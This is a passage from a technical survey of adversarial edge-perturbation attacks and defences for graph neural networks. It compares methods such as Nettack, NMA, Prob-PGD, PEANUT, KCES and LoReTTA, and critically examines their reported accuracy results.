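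The best ranking therefore depends on the defence. An attacker facing an undefended GCN should prefer dissimilar nodes with few links. Against GNNGuard, the attacker should look for similar nodes of different classes and consider removing edges, and against SVD-GCN, link hubs. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tested attacks designed for one model on the others, the attack designed for a model damaged it most in 15 of 16 cases.

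An attacker who does not know the defence cannot tailor the ranking to it in this way. But some attacks, particularly those designed for ProGNN, also worked well on other models. The main exception was SVD-GCN, which required an attack designed for it.

In the same experiments, untargeted attacks caused nodes of every degree to be misclassified at about the same rate, even though the perturbed edges mostly involved low-degree nodes. The success of targeted attacks did not depend on the target's degree if the budget grew in proportion to it. Ngo and colleagues found low-degree targets much easier to flip than high-degree ones because they gave every target the same number of changes.

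### Kernel-complexity edge sanitization

Newer filters assess an edge by more than the similarity of the two nodes it connects. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (Lee and Park, 2025) trains a model to clean a graph by showing it copies with randomly added, hidden and reweighted edges. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces KCES, which instead calculates how much each edge affects the difficulty of the whole classification task.

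1. Average every node's features with those of its neighbours, using the GCN weights, and scale each result to length one.
2. Sort the nodes into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar vectors, and give each cluster a number. These numbers form a vector y that replaces the unknown labels.
3. For each pair of nodes, compute Hᵤᵥ = s(π − arccos s)/2π, where s is the cosine similarity of their averaged features.
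4. Compute the complexity of the graph, C = 2yᵀH⁻¹y/N, where N is the number of nodes.
5. For each edge, recompute C without that edge. The absolute difference is the edge's score.
6. Delete the highest-scoring edges and train any GNN on the rest.

The complexity C is large when nodes with similar averaged features have different labels, because a model then has to separate points that lie close together. In a graph of two nodes labelled 1 and −1, C is 4.2 if their averaged features have a cosine similarity of 0.1, and it rises to 17.5 if a false edge raises the similarity to 0.9. With equal labels, the same increase would lower C from 3.8 to 2.3. A false edge between clusters mixes the features of its two ends, so it tends to raise C.

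The absolute difference discards this distinction, so an edge that greatly lowers the complexity also gets a high score. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and note that high-scoring edges in a clean graph are not necessarily harmful. They prove an upper bound on the test error after an edge is deleted, but this bound rises with the edge's score, so it doesn't justify deleting high-scoring edges first.

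Experiments on Cora and PubMed support doing so. Metattack increased the number of high-scoring edges. Deleting the highest-scoring edges preserved or improved accuracy, while deleting the lowest-scoring ones lowered it substantially. Deleting edges at random had an effect between the two.

The next table compares the percent accuracy of KCES and earlier defences when Metattack could change 25% of the edges. The two filters and KCES were each combined with a GCN. Polblogs has no features for the Jaccard filter or GNNGuard to compare.

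| Graph | GCN, no attack | GCN, attacked | SVD-GCN | Jaccard filter | GNNGuard | KCES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.7 | 53.1 | 61.9 | 75.3 | 70.8 | 83.0 |
| Citeseer | 72.5 | 57.6 | 66.3 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 71.9 |
| PubMed | 85.7 | 46.1 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.4 | 86.5 |
| Polblogs | 95.7 | 63.1 | 81.3 | – | – | 82.7 |

KCES beats the Jaccard filter on all three citation graphs, but by only about two points on Citeseer and PubMed. Its lead of almost eight points on Cora may be overstated. When Jia and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 2 to 30, KCES reached between 79.9% and 81.3% there, which would reduce the lead to about five or six points. The purifier from Lee and Park reached only 56.2% on Cora, perhaps because random edges are poor examples of the edges Metattack adds.

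The Jaccard filter did far better here than in the tests by Gu and colleagues, where a threshold recovered only 2.5 points at the same budget. One possible reason is that they used a different graph. Fewer false edges have a similarity of zero when the papers in a graph contain more words.

Results on Flickr, a large social network, suggest that some of the gains from pruning are largely unrelated to attacks. Without an attack, a GCN reached 56.2% accuracy, the Jaccard filter 74.0% and KCES 76.3%. Many of Flickr's original links evidently hurt the GCN, so a method can score well by deleting a large share of them. Jia and colleagues chose what share to delete, between 10% and 90%, by accuracy on validation nodes. Their baselines do not include a network that ignores the graph, which Mujkanovic and colleagues use as the minimum a defence should beat.

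KCES is fast enough for practical use. On PubMed, cleaning the graph and training a GCN took 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for the Jaccard filter, 415 seconds for GNNGuard and more than two hours for ProGNN. Jia and colleagues expect KCES to help less on heterophilous graphs, and found that it brought only limited gains against attacks on features.

The attacks they describe are standard ones, including Nettack, Metattack, DICE and PR-BCD, and none takes the complexity score into account. An adaptive attacker could compute the score without the victim's parameters, because it depends only on the graph, the features and the clusters. The attacker could discard candidate edges whose scores would get them deleted, much as Mujkanovic and colleagues did against the Jaccard filter, and rank the rest by the damage they would do. Whether enough harmful edges would remain is an open question.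 Mujkanovic and colleagues have published their perturbed graphs as a first test for new defences, but they warn that a defence that passes must still be tested with an attack designed against it.

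## Choosing edges by distance between node representations

A trained GCN can compute very different representations for two papers in a citation graph that share several words if their neighbours differ. Jaccard similarity, degree and distance in the graph don't capture that difference. The attacks below instead compare the representations of the two nodes an edge connects, or estimate how much an edge would change what the network computes for the whole graph. Some need a trained surrogate, while others need only the graph.

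### Link noise

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, split the effect of a false edge into two factors: how much the new neighbour disagrees with the target, and how much weight it gets in the target's average. They call the product noise. Their attacks are targeted, take place after training, and only add edges. For a target u and a node v that is not yet its neighbour,

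noise(u,v) = D(u,v) / √((dᵤ+1)(dᵥ+1)), with D(u,v) = −Σ pᵤ(c) ln pᵥ(c), summed over the classes c,

where pᵤ and pᵥ are the class probabilities that a surrogate GCN predicts for the two nodes. Both degrees go up by one because the new edge adds to them. Since dᵤ is the same for every candidate, the attacker can drop it and rank nodes by D(u,v)/√(dᵥ+1).

Fang and colleagues call D entropy, but it is usually called cross-entropy. It equals the KL divergence from pᵤ to pᵥ plus a term that depends only on the target, so ranking candidates of equal degree by D or by KL gives the same order. If the surrogate puts nearly all of the target's probability on one class, D is close to −ln q, where q is the probability it gives that class at v.

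The two factors trade off. A candidate with one link and q = 0.01 has a noise of 4.6/√3, or 2.66. For a candidate with ten links, the denominator is √12, which is twice as large. That candidate needs twice the cross-entropy to match the first one's noise, which means q = 0.0001. A hub can therefore outrank a paper with few links only if the surrogate assigns the target's class an extremely low probability at the hub.

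To compute the score, the attacker needs the graph, the features and enough labels to train the surrogate (10% of the nodes in the experiments). Without features and labels, only the degree factor would remain, and the attacker would pick the nodes with the fewest links, much as Structack does. Fang and colleagues did not test either factor alone, so their results do not show how much the predictions improve the attack over using degree alone.

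### Three attacks built on the score

The simplest attack, NGA (noise-based greedy attack), scores every candidate once on the clean graph and links the target to the highest-scoring nodes until the budget runs out. It does not measure how the new edges affect the prediction. The chosen neighbours can also push the prediction towards different classes, because D is high whenever v is evidence against the target's class, whichever class v supports instead.

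NMA (noise and margin-based attack) uses noise only to make a shortlist. An attacker with a budget of Δ edges keeps the 5Δ highest-scoring candidates. At each step, the attacker tries every remaining edge on the shortlist, measures how far the surrogate's probability for the target's true class falls, and adds the edge that lowers it most. Fang and colleagues call this fall the classification margin, although the term usually refers to the gap between two classes. Nettack's procedure is similar but considers every possible edge.

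NMAB, the boosted version, searches over sets of edges. For a budget of four, the attacker starts with 40 candidates and keeps the 12 best single edges and the 10 best sets found so far. Each step extends every set by each of the 12 edges and again keeps the 10 best results. An edge that looks second-best at first can therefore end up in the best final set.

To motivate this search, Fang and colleagues tried combinations of candidate edges for one paper in the Cora dataset. The best single edge lowered the true-class probability by 0.325, the best pair by 0.446 and the best three by 0.474. Each larger set contained the smaller one. This supports building large sets from good small ones, but NMA would also have found the best set here by choosing edges one at a time, so the example doesn't show why the wider search is necessary.

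### Success against Nettack

Fang and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test nodes in each of three graphs, with a budget equal to each target's degree. The table gives the percentage of targets that each victim model misclassified, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Graph | Victim | Nettack | FGA | NGA | NMA | NMAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 90.4 | 90.3 | 74.7 | 93.6 | 96.8 |
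| Cora | linearised GCN | 92.8 | 81.8 | 67.5 | 87.4 | 91.7 |
| Cora | GAT | 73.9 | 54.7 | 46.3 | 60.8 | 65.8 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 83.4 | 88.4 | 62.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 |
| Citeseer | linearised GCN | 86.1 | 85.3 | 68.5 | 87.8 | 90.7 |
| Citeseer | GAT | 65.0 | 51.6 | 60.2 | 63.7 | 67.0 |
| PubMed | GCN | 96.8 | 97.7 | 90.7 | 98.0 | 98.4 |
| PubMed | linearised GCN | 98.7 | 96.3 | 87.5 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| PubMed | GAT | 91.1 | 90.1 | 74.3 | 88.7 | 89.5 |

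NMAB beats Nettack in five of the nine rows. NMA beats Nettack in only four, although Fang and colleagues write that it does so in most cases. The success rates probably include some nodes that the model misclassified before the attack, since the targets were random test nodes and any wrong prediction counted as a success. That should affect all the attacks about equally.

The choice of surrogate explains part of the pattern. Nettack uses a linearised GCN, while the noise-based attacks use an ordinary GCN. NMAB leads on all three graphs when the victim is a GCN, and Nettack leads on two of the three when the victim is a linearised GCN. When the victim is a GAT, which neither surrogate matches, Nettack leads by 8.1 points on Cora and 1.6 on PubMed, while NMAB leads by 2.1 on Citeseer. So NMAB's advantage over Nettack largely depends on the attacker correctly guessing the victim's architecture.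 Comparing NMA with FGA is fairer because they use the same surrogate, and NMA beats FGA in seven of nine rows.

The shortlist also saves time. On PubMed, NMA took 1.4 seconds per attack, compared with 30.9 for Nettack. The gap was smaller on Cora, where they took 0.24 and 0.88 seconds. NMAB was slower than Nettack on Cora and Citeseer but four times as fast on PubMed. NGA never took more than 0.01 seconds and still flipped 91% of the GCN's targets on PubMed, so an attacker with many targets and little time could skip the margin calculation on that dataset.

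Almost none of the nodes that NMA and NMAB chose belonged to the target's class. On Cora, 31% of NMA's choices came from the class that the surrogate ranked second for the target. SGA, the subgraph attack, considers only nodes from that class, so it would miss the other 69%. The chosen nodes had an average of 1.7 links on Cora and 1.2 on PubMed, and the surrogate classified them with more than 99% confidence on both graphs.

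Fang and colleagues conclude that successful attacks tend to select low-degree, confidently classified nodes of other classes. Their attacks are poor evidence for this because the shortlist already selects for all three properties. Mujkanovic and colleagues provide better evidence, because their attacks on an undefended GCN used no such shortlist and still tended to select low-degree nodes of other classes.

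### Entropy, Euclidean and cosine distance

The score works with any measure of dissimilarity. Fang and colleagues repeated their attack on a GCN after replacing the cross-entropy with either the Euclidean or the cosine distance between the two nodes' representations. The table gives the success rates in percent, and its last column shows cross-entropy's lead over the better alternative.

| Attack | Graph | Euclidean | Cosine | Cross-entropy | Lead, points |
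|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGA | Cora | 67.9 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 0.3 |
| NGA | Citeseer | 45.1 | 66.6 | 64.7 | −1.9 |
| NGA | PubMed | 72.1 | 74.9 | 87.9 | 13.0 |
| NMA | Cora | 86.5 | 86.9 | 94.8 | 7.9 |
| NMA | Citeseer | 80.7 | 82.1 | 91.4 | 9.3 |
| NMA | PubMed | 89.4 | 90.1 | 97.6 | 7.5 |
| NMAB | Cora | 94.6 | 90.6 | 97.5 | 2.9 |
| NMAB | Citeseer | 91.7 | 86.8 | 93.6 | 1.9 |
| NMAB | PubMed | 93.1 | 91.3 | 97.8 | 4.7 |

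Cross-entropy did best in eight of nine comparisons; for NGA on Citeseer, cosine distance led by 1.9 points. Several of these differences are too small to rely on. NGA with cross-entropy scored 78.1% on Cora here but 74.7% in the main experiment, so the same attack can vary by more than three points between experiments. By that standard, cross-entropy clearly helps NMA on all three graphs and NGA on PubMed, but cosine's lead on Citeseer could be chance.

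Cross-entropy probably works well because a GCN averages class scores before it applies softmax. Suppose a target certainly belongs to class A, and the surrogate gives two possible neighbours probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 for A, with the rest on class B. In raw scores, B leads A by 4.6 at the first node and 9.2 at the second, so the second pushes the target towards B about twice as hard. Their cross-entropies with the target are also 4.6 and 9.2. The Euclidean distances are 1.400 and 1.414, and the cosine distances are 0.990 and 1.000, so the two nodes look almost equally good by either measure.

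Cross-entropy, like KL divergence, is sensitive to tiny probabilities. This helps here because the attacker wants the neighbour that has the strongest effect among many from other classes. The measure matters less for NMAB, probably because its longer shortlist and wider search give the attacker more chances to correct a poor ranking.

High-noise edges should be easy for some defenders to find. For example, the score in Gu and colleagues' filter includes the same KL term that NGA maximises. Fang and colleagues leave attacks on defended models to future work, so nobody knows how much of the attack's success would remain against such a filter.

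### The expected change in representations

An attacker without labels can't train the surrogate needed to compute the noise score, but can still estimate how much an edge would disturb the network's averages. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives such an estimate for untargeted attacks on an already trained model. It measures how much an edge change alters the output on average, given the features that nodes tend to have, whereas earlier theory mostly considered the worst possible features.

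Let x be one feature, such as the presence of a particular word, with one value per node. Let E = Â − Â′ be the difference between the averaging weights before and after the attack. The attack changes the averaged feature by Ex, and the squared size of that change is

Σ xᵢxⱼ (EᵀE)ᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of nodes i and j.

If x is random, each product xᵢxⱼ can be replaced by its mean, Kᵢⱼ. The expected squared change is therefore

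Σ Kᵢⱼ (EᵀE)ᵢⱼ.

The matrix K measures how similar the nodes' features are. Kᵢⱼ is large and positive if nodes i and j tend to have large values of the same sign, and negative if their values tend to have opposite signs. Zhang and colleagues estimate it by averaging xᵢxⱼ over the features in the dataset. With that estimate, the formula reduces to ‖ÂX − Â′X‖² divided by the number of features, so the attacker looks for the edges that change the neighbour-averaged features most.

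For a network with L layers, Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the expected change in the final representations. It is a constant that depends on the model, multiplied by

(L − 1)‖E‖² tr(K) + Σ Kᵢⱼ (EᵀE)ᵢⱼ,

where ‖E‖ is the spectral norm of E and tr(K) is the sum of K's diagonal. Their proof treats the square of a sum as no larger than the sum of the squares, which is not true in general. Repairing it multiplies the bound by L but leaves the expression above unchanged.

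Their attack, Prob-PGD, uses projected gradient descent to maximise only the second term, then flips the node pairs that end up with the largest weights. The attack requires the graph, the features and the victim's averaging rule, but no labels, trained weights or predictions. For deeper networks it is a heuristic, because increasing part of an upper bound may not increase the actual change.

### When the formula supports DICE

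DICE cuts edges within communities and adds edges between them. Zhang and colleagues argue that their formula explains why this works. For a network that adds up its neighbours' features without dividing by anything, they show that two changes at the same node, involving neighbours v and w, together contribute

2 σᵥ σ_w Kᵥ_w

on top of what each contributes alone, where σ is +1 for an added edge and −1 for a deleted one. If v is in another community and w in the node's own, their features tend to have opposite signs and K is negative. Adding the edge to v and deleting the edge to w makes the product σᵥσ_w negative as well, so the extra contribution is positive and the two changes reinforce each other.

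Consider a feature that is +1 for nodes in the target's community and −1 for nodes in the other. Cutting an edge between the target and a node in its own community lowers the sum over the target's neighbors by 1, and adding an edge to a node in the other community lowers it by another 1. The total change is −2, so the squared change is 4. If the attacker instead adds one edge to each community, the changes cancel and the sum stays the same.

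This argument alone isn't a reason to prefer DICE to its opposite. Cutting edges to the other community and adding edges within the target's own raises the sum by 2, so the squared change is also 4, even though these changes would make the target easier to classify. The formula measures how far the representations move, but not whether they move towards the wrong class.

Averaging breaks the tie on a homophilous graph. In the earlier example, the target has three neighbours, all in its own community, and an average of 1.

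| Change to the target's edges | New average | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Add one edge within the community | 1 | 0 |
| Cut one edge within the community | 1 | 0 |
| Add one edge to the other community | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Cut one within, add one between | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Add two edges to the other community | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Adding neighbours from the same community does not change the average, so reversing DICE has no effect here. Using both changes to add false edges has a larger effect than DICE's one cut and one addition. The formula therefore supports the "connect externally" half of DICE more strongly than the "disconnect internally" half, which matches the finding that strong attacks mostly add edges. It also relies on communities having distinct features and matching the classes, and on targets having few links to other communities that an attacker could cut.

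Some networks use the graph Laplacian, which compares each node with its neighbours instead of adding them up. Zhang and colleagues argue that for these networks, by contrast, the most effective changes at a node are all additions or all deletions, so a mixture such as DICE would not be the best choice.

### Prob-PGD against random changes

Zhang and colleagues compared Prob-PGD with flipping edges between random pairs of nodes and with Wst-PGD, an earlier attack that maximises the worst-case change. They tested node classification on Cora and graph classification on MUTAG (188 molecules) and ENZYMES (600 proteins). The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over ten trained models.

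| Data | Victim | No attack | Random | Wst-PGD | Prob-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 80.1 | 78.3 | 78.5 | 77.9 |
| Cora | linearised GCN | 80.3 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 77.5 |
| Cora | GIN | 74.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 56.7 |
| ENZYMES | GCN | 56.3 | 49.6 | 52.6 | 44.3 |
| ENZYMES | linearised GCN | 54.8 | 45.5 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| ENZYMES | GIN | 56.8 | 45.8 | 39.8 | 36.8 |
| MUTAG | GCN | 70.0 | 73.2 | 69.2 | 42.9 |
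| MUTAG | linearised GCN | 69.0 | 72.9 | 68.2 | 41.6 |
| MUTAG | GIN | 82.9 | 70.5 | 76.3 | 76.6 |

Prob-PGD did the most damage in eight of nine rows, but its lead on Cora is tiny for the two models that average over neighbours. Changing 1,000 edges, equal to 18% of the graph's total, lowered the GCN's accuracy by 2.2 points. Random changes lowered it by 1.8 points, and results varied by about half a point between models. Using features and optimisation to choose edges is therefore almost no better than choosing them at random for a GCN on a citation graph.

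The GIN lost 18 points on Cora. A GIN adds up the vectors of each node's neighbours, so many false edges at one node can shift that node's representation without limit, while an average stays within the range of the vectors that go into it. Prob-PGD changed the GIN's representations about 45 times as much as random edges did, but it changed the GCN's only 14% more than random edges did.

The larger drops on molecules and proteins come with a large budget for changing edges. Zhang and colleagues describe it as 5% of the edges, but their appendix defines it as 5% of n², where n is the number of nodes. An average MUTAG molecule has 18 atoms and about 20 bonds, so the limit is 16 changes, or 8 if n² counts each pair of atoms twice. That is equal to 40% to 80% of the molecule's bonds. Even with this budget, random changes did more damage than the attack to the GIN on MUTAG, whether the GIN had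 one, two or three internal layers.

The Prob-PGD paper leaves DICE out of its comparison on the grounds that attacks with a specific loss function are not comparable with Prob-PGD. But DICE has no loss function, and an attacker could run it on detected communities instead of labels. The paper's theory therefore explains DICE, but its experiments don't test whether Prob-PGD improves on it.

Zhang and colleagues also did not test what happens to accuracy when the attacker lacks the features. In their classification experiments, they computed K from the real features. An attacker without the features could estimate K from the graph by assuming that linked nodes have similar values, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for sensor networks. But the attack's lead on Cora was small, so a rougher estimate could erase it.

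### Earlier attacks without a victim model

Xu, Sun and colleagues, in *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening* (2022), had already tried to maximise the change in the averaging weights without using features at all. Their attacker sees only the graph, cannot query the victim, and does not even know whether it is a GNN. Different models weight neighbours differently, but Xu and colleagues showed that a whole family of these weightings, including the GCN's and that of a random walk, share the same eigenvalues. They therefore score a set of changed edges by

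| √(Σ λ′ᵢ²ᵏ) − √(Σ λᵢ²ᵏ) |,

where λᵢ and λ′ᵢ are the eigenvalues before and after the attack, and k is the number of steps over which nodes influence each other. The attacker draws a random list of candidate edges, estimates the effect of each on the eigenvalues, flips the best one, updates the estimates and repeats.

For k = 1, the score is easy to interpret because the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared GCN weights, 1/(dᵤdᵥ). Suppose two nodes each have one link, to a neighbour with d = 5. Linking the two nodes lowers this sum by 0.19. If each had nine such neighbours, the sum would fall by only 0.05. The spectral score therefore also tends to pick low-degree nodes, but it requires much more computation.

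Xu and colleagues report that their spectral attack lowered macro-F1 by an average of 5.5% in node classification and 29.5% in graph classification. (F1 combines the share of a class that the model finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right, and macro-F1 is the average over classes.) Against a GCN on Cora-ML, the attack lowered macro-F1 by 5.3 points, compared with 2.0 for random changes and 11.4 for a white-box attack. Much of the large drop in graph classification is due to the fragility of those models. On a protein dataset, random changes lowered DiffPool's macro-F1 by 24.1 points, and the spectral attack lowered it by 24.9.

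In their comparison, choosing edges by degree did worse than random changes on all four graphs when the victim was a GCN. But that version picked the edges with the highest total degree, and edge attacks on a GCN work better with low-degree nodes. The comparison did not test choosing low-degree nodes, so the spectral attack's lead over "degree" does not show how it compares with Structack's rule.

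Ignoring the model has a clearer advantage against other kinds of victim. On Cora-ML, the spectral attack lowered the macro-F1 of node2vec, which learns node vectors from random walks, by 8.3 points, and random changes lowered it by 6.4. The white-box attack, which was very strong against the GCN, lowered it by only 1.4.

TANDIS, a 2021 attack, has a similar aim for single targets. It learns which edge changes most distort a target's neighbourhood, and it requires no knowledge of the victim model or its task.

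### Injected nodes and eigenvectors

*PEANUT* does not need a surrogate model, but the attacker must query the trained model once to get its outputs for all nodes. The attacker then injects new nodes at test time. The edges to these nodes can have fractional weights, and the new nodes' features are zero by default. The injected nodes do harm by passing information between unrelated real nodes.

In a two-layer linearised GCN, information can travel from a real node to an injected one and on to another real node. If B holds the weights between real and injected nodes, and H = XW holds the class scores from each node's own features, the change in the outputs is

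B Bᵀ H.

The budget limits the sum of the squared weights in B to Δ². The change is largest when each edge's weight is proportional to the real node's entry in u₁, the leading eigenvector of HHᵀ. Nodes that share the strongest common pattern in their class scores have large entries in this vector. The attacker does not know H, so it uses the model's outputs instead. The mathematical argument for this substitution is loose, but in the tests the resulting attack changed the outputs about as much as the white-box version did, and more on PubMed.

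With the optimal weights, every node's class scores move along the same line, as they do under SepAttack. The results suggest that this can make the model put every paper in one class. When the attacker could alter the normalised weights directly, accuracy on Cora fell from 86.9% to 27.7% and macro-F1 from 86.3% to 6.2%. A model that puts every paper in one class and is right 27.7% of the time would also have a macro-F1 of 6.2%.

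In the main test, the attacker has access only to the adjacency matrix, which the model then normalises. The table compares eigenvector alignment with four simple ways to set the edge weights: at random, or in proportion to a node's degree, betweenness or eigenvector centrality. Each figure is the accuracy a linearised GCN loses, in percentage points.

| Graph | Injected nodes | Random | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality | PEANUT |
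|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Cora | 5% | 33.3 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 41.6 |
| Cora | 10% | 56.4 | 55.5 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 58.7 |
| Citeseer | 1% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Citeseer | 5% | 6.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| Citeseer | 10% | 23.9 | 11.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 30.3 |
| PubMed | 1% | 7.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| PubMed | 5% | 29.4 | 20.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
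| PubMed | 10% | 38.5 | 43.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 42.1 |

Random weights do more damage than eigenvector alignment on all three graphs when the attacker injects 1% of the nodes. At 5%, alignment does more damage on all three, but random weights still do 72% to 83% as much. So an attacker who can't see the outputs can still do most of the damage. Betweenness and eigenvector centrality barely work, probably because they put most of the weight on a few central nodes, while the other methods reach much of the graph.

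The fractional weights matter more than their direction. The budget limits the squared weights, not the number of edges, so an attacker who injects 135 nodes into Cora can add up to 366,000 weighted edges to a graph that originally has about 5,400. In the same test at 5% on Cora, random weights did more damage than all four established injection attacks. The best of these attacks lowered the model's performance by 28.3 points, and at 1% it did about three times as much damage as *PEANUT*.

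The aggregation rule also matters a lot. With 5% injected nodes on Cora, a GIN lost 50 points, while GraphSAGE, which takes a true average, lost only 3. Switching the GIN to an average reduced its loss to 5 points, and switching GraphSAGE to a sum raised its loss to 49. The protection from averaging depends on the injected features being zero. GraphSAGE lost 55 points when the attacker filled them with random positive numbers, and 52 when the attacker used random edge weights.

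Choosing edges by degree worked better outside citation graphs. In traffic forecasting, where models expect weighted edges, it increased the average error more than eigenvector alignment did on two of three road networks. On the largest network, which had 1,026 sensors, it raised the error by 6.2 at the highest budget, compared with 5.2 for random weights and 2.3 for alignment. When models predicted molecular properties, alignment did the most damage on three of five datasets.

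A defender can block much of the attack on Cora by comparing node features. When the injected nodes copied the features of random papers, the undefended model lost 46 points of accuracy at 5%. A Jaccard filter with a threshold of 0.01 cut the loss to 7 points, and a threshold of 0.05 cut it to less than one, although the stricter filter also lowered accuracy on the clean graph by about three points. SVD-based filtering gave little protection. If the model uses only whole edges, the defender could also reject fractional weights, which would force the attacker to use a version of the attack with whole edges.

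## Deleting edges from graphs that change over time

Strong attacks on citation graphs mostly add edges, so they give little evidence about which edges to delete. *LORETTA* (Pal, Bachina and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 rules for choosing deletions on graphs whose edges carry timestamps. Its attack, LoReTTA, deletes the highest-ranked edges before the victim model trains and replaces them with false ones. It is an untargeted poisoning attack on models that predict future edges instead of classifying nodes.

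### Timestamped graphs and the victim models

A continuous-time dynamic graph is a list of events (u, v, t), each recording that nodes u and v interacted at time t. The same pair can appear many times. Pal and colleagues used four such graphs:

- Wikipedia: 157,474 edits by 8,227 users to 1,000 pages
- MOOC: 411,749 actions by 7,047 students on 97 units of online courses
- UCI: 59,835 messages among 1,899 university students
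- Enron: 125,235 emails among 184 employees

Wikipedia and MOOC are bipartite, which means that edges only join users to items.

The victim models do link prediction. Given the events before time t, they estimate how likely nodes u and v are to interact at t. Each model computes a representation of both nodes at t, and a small classifier turns the two representations into a score. *TGL* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes how the models differ in summarising the past. JODIE keeps a memory vector for each node and updates it after every event. TGAT learns how much weight to give each past neighbour, based partly on the time since they interacted, and keeps no memory. TGN uses both a memory and this weighting. DySAT divides the past into snapshots and combines what it learns from each.

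The LoReTTA attacker sees the training data (the first 70% of events) but not the model's architecture, parameters or outputs. Pal and colleagues call this a strict black-box setting. In link prediction, however, the edges are also the training labels, so this attacker has labels that a black-box attacker, as Ngo and colleagues define the term, would not have.

### Deletion and replacement

The attack works as follows.

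1. Score the training edges, or the timestamps at which they occur, and delete the highest-scoring ones until the budget runs out. In the main tests the budget is 30% of the training edges.
2. For each deleted edge, draw a new timestamp from the distribution of the original ones.
3. Choose two nodes that were active shortly before that time but had never interacted, and add an edge between them.
4. Choose these nodes so that every node ends up with about as many edges as it had before.

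These limits make the changes harder to notice. Pal and colleagues adapted them from T-SPEAR, an earlier attack that Lee, Lee and Shin (2023) described in *Spear and Shield*. T-SPEAR trains a surrogate model and adds the edges that the surrogate scores as least likely. It limits the number of false edges per node, while LoReTTA is designed to preserve each node's degree. Steps 3 and 4 can conflict. With a 400-second window, every false edge joined recently active nodes, but some degrees changed. With an 1,800-second window, the degrees matched, but some of the nodes had not been active recently enough.

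The budget formally covers deletions and additions together, but the attacker spends all of it on deletions and then replaces each deleted edge, making twice as many changes as the budget allows. On Enron, 30% of the training edges is about 26,300, but the 184 people form only 16,836 pairs, so the attacker has to use the same false pairs repeatedly.

Because step 4 preserves degrees, an attacker who deletes edges at hubs must also add false edges at hubs. The results for each rule therefore reflect both which true edges were deleted and where the false edges were added.

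### The rules for choosing edges

Five rules score each edge in a graph built from all events up to that edge's time. Two others, based on Temporal EdgeRank (TER), use the order of events.

| Rule | What the attacker deletes first |
|---|---|
| Random | any edge, with equal probability |
| Degree | edges whose two nodes have the highest total degree |
| Preference | edges with the highest product of the two degrees |
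| PageRank | edges whose two nodes have the highest total PageRank |
| Jaccard | edges whose two nodes share the largest fraction of their neighbours |
| TER | events whose source node has a high temporal PageRank for the number of edges it sends |
| Combined TER | as TER, but combining the score at that time with the score at the end |

Jaccard here compares neighbours, not features. It does not work on bipartite graphs, where two linked nodes never share a neighbour.

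The other nine rules have the prefix TPR, for temporal PageRank, which Rozenshtein and Gionis (2016), in *Temporal PageRank*, devised for timestamped graphs. Their random walker can follow events only in order of time. To compute the scores, they keep two numbers for each node: its score r and the weight s of the walks waiting there. In the simplest version, when u contacts v,

- r(u) and s(u) each rise by 1 − α,
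- r(v) and s(v) then each rise by α·s(u), and
- s(u) returns to zero,

where α is the probability that a walk continues.

Pal and colleagues compare the scores of all nodes before and after each timestamp, and delete the events at the timestamps where the scores change most. The nine rules differ in how they measure that change. TPR-cosine uses the angle between the two score vectors, TPR-Euclidean uses the distance between them, and TPR-Jaccard compares the sets of top-ranked nodes. TPR-Chebyshev uses the largest change at any one node, TPR-MSS uses the average absolute change, and TPR-MSS² uses the change in the average score. In the version above, scores can only rise, so the last two measures are equal.

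The remaining rules use KL divergence, JS divergence and Wasserstein distance to compare the importance of all nodes at two times, rather than a surrogate's predictions for two nodes. Pal and colleagues do not define the distance between nodes used to calculate the Wasserstein distance.

Ranking timestamps is often close to ranking single edges. The Wikipedia graph, for example, records timestamps in seconds and has one edit every 17 seconds on average.

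### Six messages, three different choices

Suppose eight people send six messages, one at a time, and α is 0.5. The table gives three scores for each message. The last two measure the change in temporal PageRank.

| Time | Message | Degree | Euclidean | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a to h | 2 | 0.56 | – |
| 2 | b to h | 3 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| 3 | c to h | 4 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 4 | d to e | 2 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
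| 5 | e to f | 3 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 6 | f to g | 3 | 0.66 | 0.07 |

An attacker who ranks by degree deletes the third message, because h has the most contacts by then. An attacker who ranks by Euclidean distance deletes the sixth, because it can extend a walk that began at d and passed through e and f. If the last three messages had come in the reverse order, the static graph would be the same, but no walk could have continued from one to the next, and all six messages would score 0.56.

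Using cosine distance selects the second message, because scores accumulate over time and a new message changes the direction of the score vector most when few messages came before it. Of two rules based on the same temporal PageRank, one can therefore delete edges early in the record and the other late.

### What the percentages measure

The results are mean reciprocal ranks (MRR). For each real event in the test period, the model ranks the true edge against false ones, and the event's score is 1 divided by the true edge's rank. The MRR is the average of these scores. If the true edges rank first, second and tenth, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 53%. Lee and colleagues used 100 random false edges per event, so random guessing gives an MRR of about 5%. A lower MRR after an attack means more damage.

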